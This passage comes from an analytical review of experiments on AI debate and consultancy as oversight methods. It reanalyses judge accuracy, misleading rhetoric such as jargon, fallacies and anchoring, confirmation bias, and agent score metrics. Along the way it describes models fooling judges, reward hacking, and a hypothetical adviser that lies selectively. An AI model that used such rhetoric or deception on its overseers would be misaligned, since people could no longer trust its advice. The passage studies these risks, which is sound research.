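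Of the judges who were wrong, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Random wavering can account for roughly a quarter of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

These numbers can't rule out a less random kind of wavering. Some people who chose the false statement may have misread it, or picked it because it sounded plausible, and would have changed their minds after a few minutes' thought. Testing this would take a group that answered twice without reading any arguments, which Carro and colleagues didn't have. The closest comparison is the group that heard a consultant. They changed their answers more often than the debate judges did, but 16 moved towards the truth and 18 away from it.

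The final accuracy, 53 of 92, is also less impressive than the rise. Someone who guessed on every question would expect to get 46 right, and would land at least 7 away from 46, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The data are consistent with a true accuracy between 47% and 68%. So there is good evidence that the debates moved this group towards the truth, but the final score alone doesn't show that its members could tell true statements from false ones.

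In two other conditions of the same study, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three conditions, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. If everyone were guessing, a final result this far from half would occur only about 0.2% of the time. In this larger sample, people were clearly better than chance after the debate, but the gain was 10 points instead of 16.

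The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the separate results suggest. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% came from different groups of people, and the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Comparing how much each group changed gives stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.03), but this depends partly on the debate group's low starting point. Carro and colleagues report that debate produced a significant improvement and consultancy did not, which is a weaker finding than a significant difference between the two.

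### Whether a correction carries over to related claims

A leader who learns that one forecast was wrong should probably reconsider others that relied on the same assumption. To test whether people do this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the new question might be whether the aircraft in an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight or on a test flight that showed supersonic travel to be infeasible.

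Before the debate, 50.6% of these people were right about the first pair of statements, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the second pair. Some of the change may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs, and the final score was not reliably above 50%.

The researchers suggest that the benefit transferred, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered about the statement they had seen debated. But the true difference between these scores could be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The study had too few participants to distinguish complete transfer from very little.

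The people who started with a false general belief were right 31.3% of the time on the old question and 47.9% of the time on the new one. The grounded group hardly changed, going from 73.2% to 70.7%. We would expect this pattern if debate corrected the general belief behind a mistake, but also if the new questions were less misleading than the old ones.

### Votes and discussions among several judges

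Most leaders hear advice with others present, and several judges can sometimes correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried combining judgments in two ways, by counting votes and by letting people talk after reading the debate.

| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | none held |
| Vote weighted by confidence (same groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | none held |
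| Discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The researchers simulated the votes by taking individual answers from people who had read the same debate, putting them into groups of three afterwards, and working out what each group would have decided. In the weighted vote, people who said they were more confident counted for more. Both kinds of vote improved significantly after the debate (p = 0.028). The weighted vote got only two more groups right than the simple one, so there is little reason to prefer it on this evidence.

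Most of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For judges who are right 58.6% of the time, as in the combined data above, this gives 63%, very close to the 62.5% in the table. Voting improves accuracy only when individual judges do better than chance. If *p* is 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

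A leader's choice of advisers could matter more than their number. In half of the groups, most members had started with the false general belief. Debate raised these groups' accuracy from 19.4% to 41.7%, so they were still wrong more often than right. In groups where most members were grounded, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. The formula also assumes that members' mistakes are unrelated, which is unrealistic for a cabinet or staff whose members share a party and read the same briefings.

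Groups of two to four people held the discussions in an online chat, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and ended the session after 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy had risen after the debate, and the discussion did not raise it further. Six people changed from wrong to right during the discussion and seven changed from right to wrong.

Discussion made people more confident. Among those who had started with the false general belief, average confidence rose from about 63 to 68 while accuracy stayed at 48%. Someone observing the meeting might have mistaken the rise in confidence for progress toward an answer.

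In the mixed discussions, each person joined a chat with two AI models, one assigned to defend each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. These people had already read three rounds of AI debate, so another three rounds may have added little.

None of these discussions lasted more than about ten minutes, and the participants were strangers with no stake in the result. Officials who know the subject might bring up facts that the debaters missed, but people chosen for not knowing it could hardly do so. For judges who don't know the subject, it seems better to collect separate verdicts before anyone speaks. Khan and colleagues' results from combining several people's separate verdicts on story debates also suggest this.

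### Handing the judging to an AI system

A busy leader might have an AI system read the debate and report a verdict, perhaps after telling it their own views. Both research groups tried similar arrangements and got conflicting results.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a persona copied from each human judge, listing age, income, education, politics, religion and answers to questions about COVID-19. After debates, these simulated judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% accurate when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human judges at 70.1%. The researchers see the simulated judges as promising supervisors for advanced AI systems.

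Personas didn't make GPT-4o a very good stand-in for particular people, though. It agreed with the corresponding person's verdict on a debate 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of about 70% and 78% would agree 61% of the time even if their mistakes were independent. Personas did make the model more accurate, but it isn't clear why.

Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%. So an AI judge instructed to adopt the leader's beliefs may take the debate as further support for the leader's mistake.

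These judges were models playing a role, and the two parts of their instructions may have conflicted. A low score could mean that a model stuck to its role, not that the arguments failed to convince it. This distinction matters little to someone who gives an AI assistant the same kind of instruction, because the verdict would be the same either way.

Without an assigned belief, the leading AI models already knew most of the answers, as discussed in the earlier comparison of human and AI judges. Smaller models that anyone can download had more to learn, but debate lowered the accuracy of all three that the researchers tested. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

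When panels of AI judges had to reach a consensus, their agreement mostly reflected which side had started with more members, and a leader might not notice this. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the true belief and some with the false one, and had them discuss the debate. In panels of three that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. In panels that didn't need a consensus, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the false belief adopted it (17.7%).

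Panels that mixed different AI models did better than panels made of copies of one model. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven but slightly lowered it in panels of copies. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. Asking several different chatbots is probably better than asking one chatbot the same question seven times.

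### Disputed facts and disputed policies

Although COVID-19 and climate change are politically charged, these results may not extend to political advice. The researchers could measure accuracy only because each claim had an answer that experts could check. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized topics because these often have no such answer. A debate on those topics might change people's minds, but researchers couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement, so studying attitudes on them requires a different kind of experiment.

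A laboratory can test whether a cloth mask stops fewer particles than a surgical one. The decision to require masks in schools next winter depends on that result and on much else, including how many children would wear them properly and how much the rule would interfere with teaching. Someone then has to decide how many prevented infections would justify a given amount of lost learning, and two people who agree on every measurement and forecast can still disagree about that.

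Rahman and colleagues' choice of claims made their experiment less relevant to policy. They left out vague claims and any whose truth depended on a particular time or context, such as case counts from a certain period. This was sensible for an accuracy test, since a claim that was true in 2020 may be false now. But policy decisions are nearly always about a particular time and place, and much of the argument is about whether evidence from one setting applies in another.

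Even factual answer keys are hard to get right. No subject experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote. One general belief they counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, depends on what counts as an organ. Elasky and colleagues, who tested AI judges on programming, logic and mathematics, rejected several sets of questions partly because the machine-generated answer labels were often wrong. If labels can be unreliable in those fields, a score for judgments about foreign policy would need a very careful defence.

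These experiments also guaranteed that exactly one of the two answers was right. In politics both sides may be wrong, and there is some evidence that debate makes this harder to notice. Elasky and Nakasako had two copies of GPT-5 each write a solution to a programming problem and defend it before an AI judge. When both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the correct verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and only 11% of the time after debate. The researchers think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. They later dropped this design, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with people. But a leader who hears one adviser argue for an immediate strike and another for new sanctions could make the same mistake and not consider whether both plans would fail.

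## Detective cases argued with misleading rhetoric

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the theoretical argument that even if the rules keep every statement accurate, a debater can still mislead a judge by influencing how the judge interprets the evidence. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested something similar on people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had one side of a debate argue in a misleading style and found that judges picked that side 58.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if style made no difference.

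### Why detective stories suit the test

Liu and colleagues used four cases from a collection of 191 short mysteries that Del and Fishel took from a puzzle website in *True Detective* (2022). Each mystery is about 1,200 words long and has a list of suspects and a solution by its author.

In *The Diamond Necklace*, a wealthy hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a dinner party and later finds it gone. The thief is Fiona Duncan, who brought a purse, left the room to wash her hands, and wore pointed heels that dent the carpet. Colonel Barrow is innocent, but he also left the room, and his baggy suit has very large pockets. A debater can accuse either guest without inventing anything. Both debaters have the whole story, so neither has better evidence, and they have to argue about what the evidence means. Two intelligence analysts may disagree about the same satellite photographs in much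 the same way, but the story has a known solution.

The solution isn't always compelling, though. Website readers solve 47% of these mysteries at the first attempt, usually choosing from four suspects, and Del and Fishel concede that some of the puzzles may be ill-defined. In *The Missing Briefcase*, the thief is a railway porter whose aloof manner and well-pressed uniform supposedly give him away, but a sensible judge could disagree.

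### Four ways to mislead

In each debate, one side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom website readers had found most suspicious. Over six turns, each side recounted the facts that suited it, then accused its suspect, then replied to the other side. The judge read the debate but not the story.

The researchers generated one plain debate for each story. They then had an AI model rewrite one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles:

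- Anchoring exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first information they receive. The debater picks a fact from its opening and measures everything that comes later against it.
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, of which the researchers used seven. In a false dilemma, for example, the debater presents two explanations as the only possible ones.
- Needless jargon makes ordinary facts sound technical. One example in the instructions calls a gap in a witness's account "a localized temporal inconsistency".
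- Extra length means adding a second reason, with its own supporting facts.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and, for each of the four styles, two versions that helped the culprit's accuser and two that helped the other side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, gave each of them one debate, and offered 50 cents for naming the culprit. They excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Of the 369 who remained, 297 had judged a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

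Giving the misleading style to each side in turn separates persuasion from correctness. If only the false side had used jargon, a drop in accuracy could have meant either that jargon persuaded judges or that it confused them and made them guess. If only the true side had used it, jargon might have seemed to help judges find the truth. In this design, the side with the rewritten argument is right about half the time, so a perfect judge and a judge who guessed at random would both pick it 50% of the time. A rate above 50% shows that the rewriting itself drew judges to that side.

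### How far the judges moved

Judges picked the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used the misleading style, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The shift towards the side using that style, measured as half the difference between these rates, was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

The published totals also imply that judges named the culprit about 60% of the time when the manipulation helped the true side and about 43% when it helped the false side. In plain debates they were right 51% of the time. The style therefore seems to have helped the false side about as much as the true side, although the study was too small to detect a modest difference. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but the two results are compatible because both sides improved together in that study.

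| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Needless jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own, even before the researchers corrected for running four tests. The estimates are also too similar to rank (p = 0.956 for a difference among them). The study is evidence about the four styles taken together, and a leader's staff can't use it to decide whether to worry more about jargon or about long memos.

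Extra length is the least convincing example of a bias, because the longer version contained more evidence. One judge who read such a version sided against Colonel Barrow because of his large pockets, a detail from the second reason the researchers had prepared against him. Being swayed by another relevant fact is reasonable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, similarly traced AI systems' advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much more information the AI systems delivered. Without the 72 judges who read the longer versions, the pooled shift would still be roughly 8 points.

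In plain debates, judges picked the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when that speaker used the misleading style. So the manipulation seems to have helped only second speakers. This may be chance, since there were so few plain debates and judges, but it leaves some doubt about whether the styles would help a debater in either position.

### Accuracy without any manipulation

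Of the 72 people who judged plain debates, 37 (51%) named the culprit, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The data are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 63%. Across all the debates, accuracy varied widely between stories. The last column below covers the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Culprit and innocent rival | Website readers calling each guilty | Debate judges who were right |
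|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Eddie's mother; Eddie | 1,463; 289 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Fiona Duncan; Colonel Barrow | 1,040; 913 | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Tony; Casey | 1,161; 190 | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Porter 3; Porter 2 | 830; 594 | 29% |

In the trophy case, people who read the whole story on the website blamed Tony about six times as often as Casey, while the debate judges split evenly. The comparison is rough, because the website readers could vote on every suspect and most of the judges had read a manipulated debate. Still, for at least two of these cases, reading a thousand-word story seems a better way to find the culprit than reading a debate about it.

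The design of the debates may explain some of this. In a plain debate, each side's accusation rested on a single prepared reason, so a suspect with much evidence against them looked little worse than one with almost none. The researchers also regenerated any debate in which an AI grader gave either side less than 27 out of 30 for quality, so a false accusation that would normally have sounded weak was redone until it passed. Style can probably matter more in debates this evenly matched than in a dispute where the evidence clearly favours one side.

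Liu and colleagues also report that judges did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% right, against 41%), and they attribute this to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace cases and always second in the other two, so the difference could just as well be due to the quarterback and necklace cases being easier. The main result avoids this problem because in every story each side used the misleading styles in turn.

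### Whether judges noticed

After deciding, judges rated how noticeable any biased debating had been. Of those who read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing at least some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain debate. Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) correctly named the side using the misleading style, and 33 (11%) recognised the style from a description. Judges recognised extra length most often, but only 15 of 72 did so.

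The 88 judges who correctly identified the biased side had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Perhaps people discount an argument once they notice it is biased. However, judges were asked which side was biased after they gave their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side has a reason to call it biased.

These 88 judges found the culprit about as often as the others (52% against 51%). This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the manipulation pointed towards the truth about half the time. A judge who ignored it completely would therefore avoid about as many wrong answers as they would miss right ones.

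None of the judges' self-reports predicted whether they would resist the misleading rhetoric. Judges who said they knew the particular bias in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't, and experience judging debates did not reliably protect them. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

Style may also make bad reasoning harder to see. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people's accuracy at telling whether an argument contained a fallacy fell by 5.5% in relative terms after an AI model gave the argument an emotional framing. People also found arguments more convincing when they noticed no fallacy.

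### Selected debates and an opponent who could not reply

Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one AI judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. One jargon-filled version of the trophy debate cut the number of AI judges naming the culprit from five to zero.

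This screening probably makes the estimate higher than it would be for a debater who just used more jargon. It may also have favoured drafts that were better argued in ways unrelated to the four styles, in which case better arguments caused some of the shift. But the screening was mild compared with training a model to win debates, and a model trained that way could produce a shift larger than 8.6 points.

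The other limit is that the opponent's turns stayed the same when the manipulated side's turns changed. The opponent therefore could not point out the third possibility missing from a false dilemma or translate jargon into plain words. Even in the plain debates, each debater replied to a prepared summary of the other side's case and never saw its actual wording. The estimate is probably too high for a live debate, where the opponent could object to such tactics.

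Nobody knows how large the overestimate is. A live opponent would have to use words on the correction, and the judge would have to accept it. Dishonest debaters in the physics experiments often got away with evasion even though their opponents could answer them. Extra length might work better against a live opponent with a word limit, who would have to leave some points unanswered. The paper's title says that cognitive biases compromise debate, but the experiment shows only that rhetoric sways judges when the other side doesn't answer it.

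### Judges who relied on inconsistencies

Judges who focus on inconsistencies may be harder to mislead. According to their written explanations, eight people who read manipulated debates based their decision mainly on an inconsistency in someone's account. Two of the eight (25%) sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). Four of the eight correctly named the manipulated side, compared with 29% of the others.

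All eight had read the quarterback story, the easiest of the four, and all eight named the culprit. Six of them must therefore have read debates in which the misleading style supported the wrong suspect, and they weren't misled. The other two chose the side argued in the misleading style because it was right. But the story's solution depends on noticing that Eddie's mother says his packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter, when it was in his locker at school. Anyone who caught this contradiction had practically solved the case, so the eight may have succeeded by finding that clue rather than through a habit that would help elsewhere.

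The researchers found a similar pattern with physical evidence. Judges who relied on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges, but the advantage came from the necklace case, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. In the quarterback case, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

The result for inconsistencies comes from only eight people and one story, so it is tentative but worth testing further. A proper test would pick judges at random, ask them to list contradictions before deciding, and use stories whose solutions depend on different kinds of clue.

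## Debate compared with an adviser who is usually right

Most experiments with human judges compare debate with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A leader would soon stop listening to an adviser like that. If an AI adviser is right 95% of the time, a leader who always believes it is also right 95% of the time. Debate improves on this only if the leader is right more than 95% of the time after hearing both sides.

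### When judging beats deferring

Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is right, *a* the probability that the judge accepts right advice, and *b* the probability that the judge rejects wrong advice. Then

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the earlier formula for ordinary consultancy, under which a judge with *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.40 scored 65%. With an adviser who is right 95% of the time, the same judge scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 87.5%. A judge who defers to the adviser on everything scores 95%.

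Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The judge catches 20 of the 50 but also throws out 95 of the 950. Judging beats deference only if

*b* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side is how many times likelier the judge is to reject wrong advice than right advice. When the adviser is wrong half the time, the right side is 1, so any ability to tell right advice from wrong is enough. The right side rises to 3 for an adviser who is right 75% of the time and 19 for one who is right 95% of the time. With the 95% adviser, even a judge who rejected every piece of wrong advice could reject no more than about 5% of the right advice.

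The same arithmetic applies to debate. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates. If judges do equally well whichever answer the adviser favours, *a* and *b* are both 0.88, and the judges' accuracy is 88% for any value of *p*. Debate then beats deferring to the adviser only when the adviser is right less than 88% of the time. Judges would probably do worse on the questions the adviser gets wrong, since those tend to be harder.

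People who know that an adviser is usually right have good reason to trust it more, which changes both *a* and *b*. It therefore isn't enough to measure them with a consultant that is wrong half the time and put in a realistic *p* afterwards. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave people an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time and told them it was correct most of the time.

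### Arguments for both answers

Study 1 had 192 participants from Prolific. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

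| | Accuracy | Compared with the model's 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 69% | significantly lower (p = 0.003) |
| Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% | no clear difference (p = 0.37) |
| All participants | 71% | significantly lower (p = 0.007) |

Participants did much better than they had alone, but they would have done better still by copying the model's answers. Reading both arguments gave no significant overall advantage. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference either.

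The published counts allow a rough estimate of *a* and *b*. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right, so *b* was about 38%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so *a* must have been about 82%. These participants were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as to reject a right one, but they needed to be three times as likely.

Participants contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In another 12, the participant had pressed the wrong button, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions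 may not work on a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. If there really was no loss, the four-point overall difference between the groups implies a gain of roughly 16 points on the questions the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar gain with AI judges when the debater chose its side, but those judges lost some accuracy when the debater chose the right answer.

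This is the study's most encouraging result for a leader worried about bad advice, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. They had planned to test whether the arguments made people better at moving towards the model only when it was right, and that test showed no significant effect (p = 0.48). The arguments did, however, clearly reduce trust in the model in general. During the conversation, the odds participants gave to the model's answer typically rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them.

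Lower trust also had a drawback. Participants who read both arguments had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), meaning their stated probabilities were further from the truth, although their accuracy was no lower. The researchers point out that confidently deferring to an adviser who is usually right scores well on this measure.

Two arguments written in advance are also a limited form of debate, because neither side answers the other. Recchia has since co-written *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

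### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Unlike a leader's staff, the participants in Study 1 could not look things up. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancer stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, stated a new probability, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of six points to research that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

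Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

After the web search, the freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers rose less than confidence in right ones, but it rose even in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Many freelancers said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

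Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it is sensible, since finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, but these searches often wouldn't have. When the researchers showed experts the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the experts thought only 39% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. An official who spends 20 minutes failing to refute a legal opinion may likewise come away too sure of it.

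Measuring only the average change makes the search look more useful. Without the list, the odds that freelancers gave to the correct answer roughly doubled on average between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing the search. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so this average would also have risen if freelancers had just become more confident in everything it wrote.

Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the people who had GPT-4's help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers did harm, but the result suggests that a leader could take the simple precaution of having someone research a question before seeing the AI adviser's answer.

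Suppose the researcher is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible answers, they would agree on about 62% of questions, and the shared answer would be right 89% of the time. The leader could then look harder at the questions where they disagreed. Their mistakes are probably somewhat related, because hard questions are hard for both, so the real benefit would be smaller. A researcher who reads the AI's answer first, and grows more confident in it while researching, gives the leader much less of a second opinion.

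### The reanalysis of an earlier success

Bowman and colleagues had reported a better result in 2022. People who talked with an AI model did better than the model alone or people working alone, both on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and on questions about QuALITY stories that they had only five minutes to look at. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model, which the instructions for Study 1 had also recommended.

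Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, the AAAI conference version of their paper. On MMLU, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

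Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In a made-up example, a person who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 55% alone. If the model is right on 75% of all questions, and also on 75% of those the person doesn't know, the two together score 85% (40% plus three quarters of 60%). This is higher than either scores alone, even though nobody has judged an argument. The advantage over the model alone disappears if the model also gets right every question the person knows.

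The transcripts aren't proof that this happened, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. On the QuALITY stories, where participants could hardly know the answer beforehand, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy. So the reanalysis weakens the case that people are good at cross-examining a model, at least for factual questions, but it doesn't explain the gain on stories.

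Wider evidence also suggests that people struggle to improve on an adviser who is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination usually did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better than the people, but did better than either when the people were better. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, combining them no longer had an overall disadvantage.

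In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes is correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser in which another oversight method had beaten this approach. They recommend open consultancy as the standard comparison for future experiments.

### Why researchers might not want deference to win

Many researchers who work on debate would not accept average accuracy as the test of an adviser. An adviser that is right 95% of the time because its developers trained it to be honest might be right less often under different training. Roger introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024 for a training method in which a model picks a side and earns a reward when the evaluator believes it. The consultants in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues were not trained this way, so their accuracy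 doesn't show how accurate an adviser would be after learning to convince its judges.

The *p* in the formula above may depend on how people supervise the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found evidence of this in mathematics, where a model trained without a critic became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael uses a long report on public policy as an example of work that people can't reward properly, because they don't understand the science or the implications. If debate helps people reward better reports, leaders may benefit without hearing a debate.

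Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a judge's accuracy gives no direct evidence about training. They also want to know how much a procedure would amplify a model's existing mistakes. A commenter on their work proposed training a consultant to be both convincing and slightly bad, to test whether the procedure rewards honesty or the researchers were just lucky to have an honest model.

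Deception is a separate problem for the formula, which treats wrong advice as random. Suppose an AI adviser is right about everything except the regulation of the company that made it. It could be right 95% of the time overall, yet a leader who deferred to it would be misled every time that subject came up. For cases like this, Michael and colleagues recommend pairing a persuasive model with an adversary who can point out its lies. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' experiments similarly argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, while granting that open consultancy is more realistic in some ways.

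This reply gives developers a good reason to keep studying debate. It is less useful to a leader who is deciding now how to take advice. That leader can't retrain the adviser and needs to know whether the debate will improve the decision.

### Scoring the advantage of truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they tried a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score very well on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

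They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. Run the procedure once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system defended. Their "agent score difference" is

log(probability when defending the truth) − log(probability when defending the falsehood)

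If the judge assigns 80% probability to a truthful adviser's answer and 60% to a lying adviser's, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 100%, so a liar does as well as an honest adviser and the difference is zero. In a debate between two copies of a model writing at the same time, a judge who gives the true answer 80% must give the false one 20%, so the difference is about 1.39.

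The measure does not depend on how often current models choose to be honest. Neither does the accuracy score from ordinary consultancy, which depends only on how much more often the judge accepts a right consultant than a wrong one. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor model of a leader's adviser but a fairly good way to find out what training would reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it the wrong comparison even for that purpose, and using logarithms can indeed change the ranking. Persuading the judge 20% of the time with the truth and 10% with a lie gives 0.69, compared with 0.29 in the first example, although the gap in percentage points is smaller.

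Their own experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini as the judge, and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. Debate gave truth the largest advantage of the procedures they tested, and the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Consultancy, in which the judge could talk with the adviser, did worse than letting the judge answer alone and worse than having it read one argument without conversation. The second result suggests that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate.

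The experiment had no human judges, and the "liars" were models instructed to defend a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how well current models can imitate a dishonest one, and may hold only where someone knows the right answer.

### Rare but costly bad advice

A leader who worries mainly about a few disastrous mistakes needs to know how much wrong advice the judge accepts and how much right advice the judge rejects. Average accuracy does not show either number. The table applies the formula to 1,000 pieces of advice from an adviser who is right 95% of the time. The debate row assumes that judges are 88% accurate whether the adviser is right or wrong.

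| Procedure | Accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the adviser | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| Judge one adviser (*a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.40) | 87.5% | 30 | 95 |
| Judge a debate (*a* = *b* = 0.88) | 88% | 6 | 114 |

In this example, debate looks only slightly more accurate than judging one adviser and clearly less accurate than deference. But it lets through only 6 pieces of wrong advice, compared with 50 under deference, while needlessly rejecting 114 pieces of right advice. Debate therefore beats deference if following wrong advice is at least 2.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice (114 divided by the 44 mistakes debate catches). Judging one adviser beats deference only if following wrong advice is at least 4.75 times as harmful.

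When bad advice is rare but very harmful, evaluations should therefore report the share of wrong advice that the judge catches alongside the share of right advice that the judge rejects, and weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

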